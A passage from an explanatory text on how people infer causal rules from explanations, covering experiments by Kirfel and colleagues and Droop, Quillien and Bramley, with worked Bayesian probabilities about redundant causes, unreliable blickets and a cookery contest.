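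2. They read that Ben, an invented participant, had seen one of these scenes and cited a particular event. The picture hid the details that would have revealed the rule. They then marked, from 0 to 100, how sure they were that both events had been needed.

The average was 74 when Ben cited the unusual event and 27 when he cited the usual one.

This is reasonable, given the percentages from the first stage. If the two rules are equally likely at the start, the probability that both events were needed, given that Ben cited the unusual one, is 0.87/(0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725, very close to people's 74. If he cited the usual one, it is 0.13/(0.13 + 0.67) = 0.16. Kirfel and colleagues give 0.275 for this second case, but that is 1 minus the first answer, which Bayes's rule does not justify. So when Ben cited the usual event, people leaned the right way but were more cautious than they needed to be.

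They also seem to have considered what they would have said in Ben's place. The 80 people who had switched from the unusual event to the usual one changed their estimates by 59 points depending on what Ben cited. The 44 who had chosen the unusual event under both rules changed theirs by 31 points.

All of the information about the rule comes from Ben's choice between two statements. In Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard's *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), a listener first rules out the situations in which the speaker's statement would be false, and then considers why the speaker chose it over something else. Harding and colleagues assume that each of two redundant events is a cause, so Ben's statement is true under both rules and the first step rules out neither. If "because" instead required a complete cause in the sense of Halpern's 2015 definition, naming a single event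 would be false under the disjunctive rule, and people should have concluded that both events were needed whichever one Ben named. They didn't, which suggests that in ordinary speech one of two redundant events can be cited alone. Halpern could accept this, since he lets us read "part of a cause" as "cause".

The inference is less reliable outside the laboratory. In the experiment, Ben had to name one event, and participants knew that only two rules were possible and had just practiced choosing explanations for each. The ranger could have named both events, and may blame the arsonist simply out of anger.

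### Causes that work only some of the time

If a blicket is perfectly reliable, a single failure to light the box on its own shows that it needs a partner. Real causes are often unreliable, so a dark box may mean either that the block needs a partner or that it happened to fail. Jiang and Lucas therefore treat the number of causes an effect requires and the reliability of those causes as two separate things to learn.

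Suppose that A and B are both blickets, that each works or fails independently of the other, and that the box never lights by itself:

| | Box lights with A alone | Box lights with both |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough, each works 80% of the time | 80% | 96% |
| Both are needed, each works 80% of the time | 0% | 64% |
| Either is enough, each works 40% of the time | 40% | 64% |

If we know that blickets work 80 percent of the time, trials with both blocks can help tell the rules apart. Over many trials, the box will light about 96 percent of the time under the disjunctive rule and 64 percent under the conjunctive rule. But if we don't know how reliable blickets are, a rate of 64 percent fits either rule, as the last two rows show, so we need to test A alone again. A single success proves that A doesn't need B. Failures can't prove that A needs B, though each one makes it more likely. A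 blicket that works 40 percent of the time would fail three times in a row, as D did, in about one case in five.

Even someone who knows the rule may not know what happened on a particular occasion. Droop, Quillien and Bramley (2025), in *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation*, use the example of a cookery contest, in which a contestant can make a main course, a dessert or both, and the judges may or may not like each dish. Let A and B be 1 if she finishes the main course and the dessert, and let Aᵤ and Bᵤ be 1 if the judges like them. If one successful dish is enough, the equation is

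win = (A and Aᵤ) or (B and Bᵤ).

If she needs two, the "or" becomes "and". We see A, B and the result, but not Aᵤ or Bᵤ.

Suppose she finishes both dishes and wins. If she needed two successes, the judges must have liked both. If one was enough, we have to estimate. In one of Droop and colleagues' settings, the chance that the judges like the dish is 10 percent for one and 80 percent for the other. Let the first be the main course. Her chance of winning is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82, and given that she won:

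- the judges liked only the dessert with probability 0.72/0.82, or 88 percent;
- they liked both with probability 0.08/0.82, or 10 percent;
- they liked only the main course with probability 0.02/0.82, or 2 percent.

The win is probably not a case of symmetric overdetermination, even though the rule is disjunctive and both dishes were there, because the main course most likely contributed nothing. The same doubt arises about the forest if dropped matches often go out. We can know that lightning struck, that the arsonist dropped a match and that either could have burned the forest, and still not know whether the match caught.

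Droop and colleagues asked 284 people to explain results like these by choosing one fact. Participants chose a hidden fact, such as that the judges liked the dessert, 61 percent of the time, even though they had to infer it. Droop and colleagues suggest that people may prefer explanations that pass on the results of their own reasoning. When participants did cite a dish after a win with both dishes finished, they tended to cite the one that contestants rarely finished. The correlation model predicts this preference even where one successful dish is enough to win. If that prediction is right, speakers would favor the rarer cause under both rules when causes are unreliable, so a listener who hears it cited would learn less about which rule applies.
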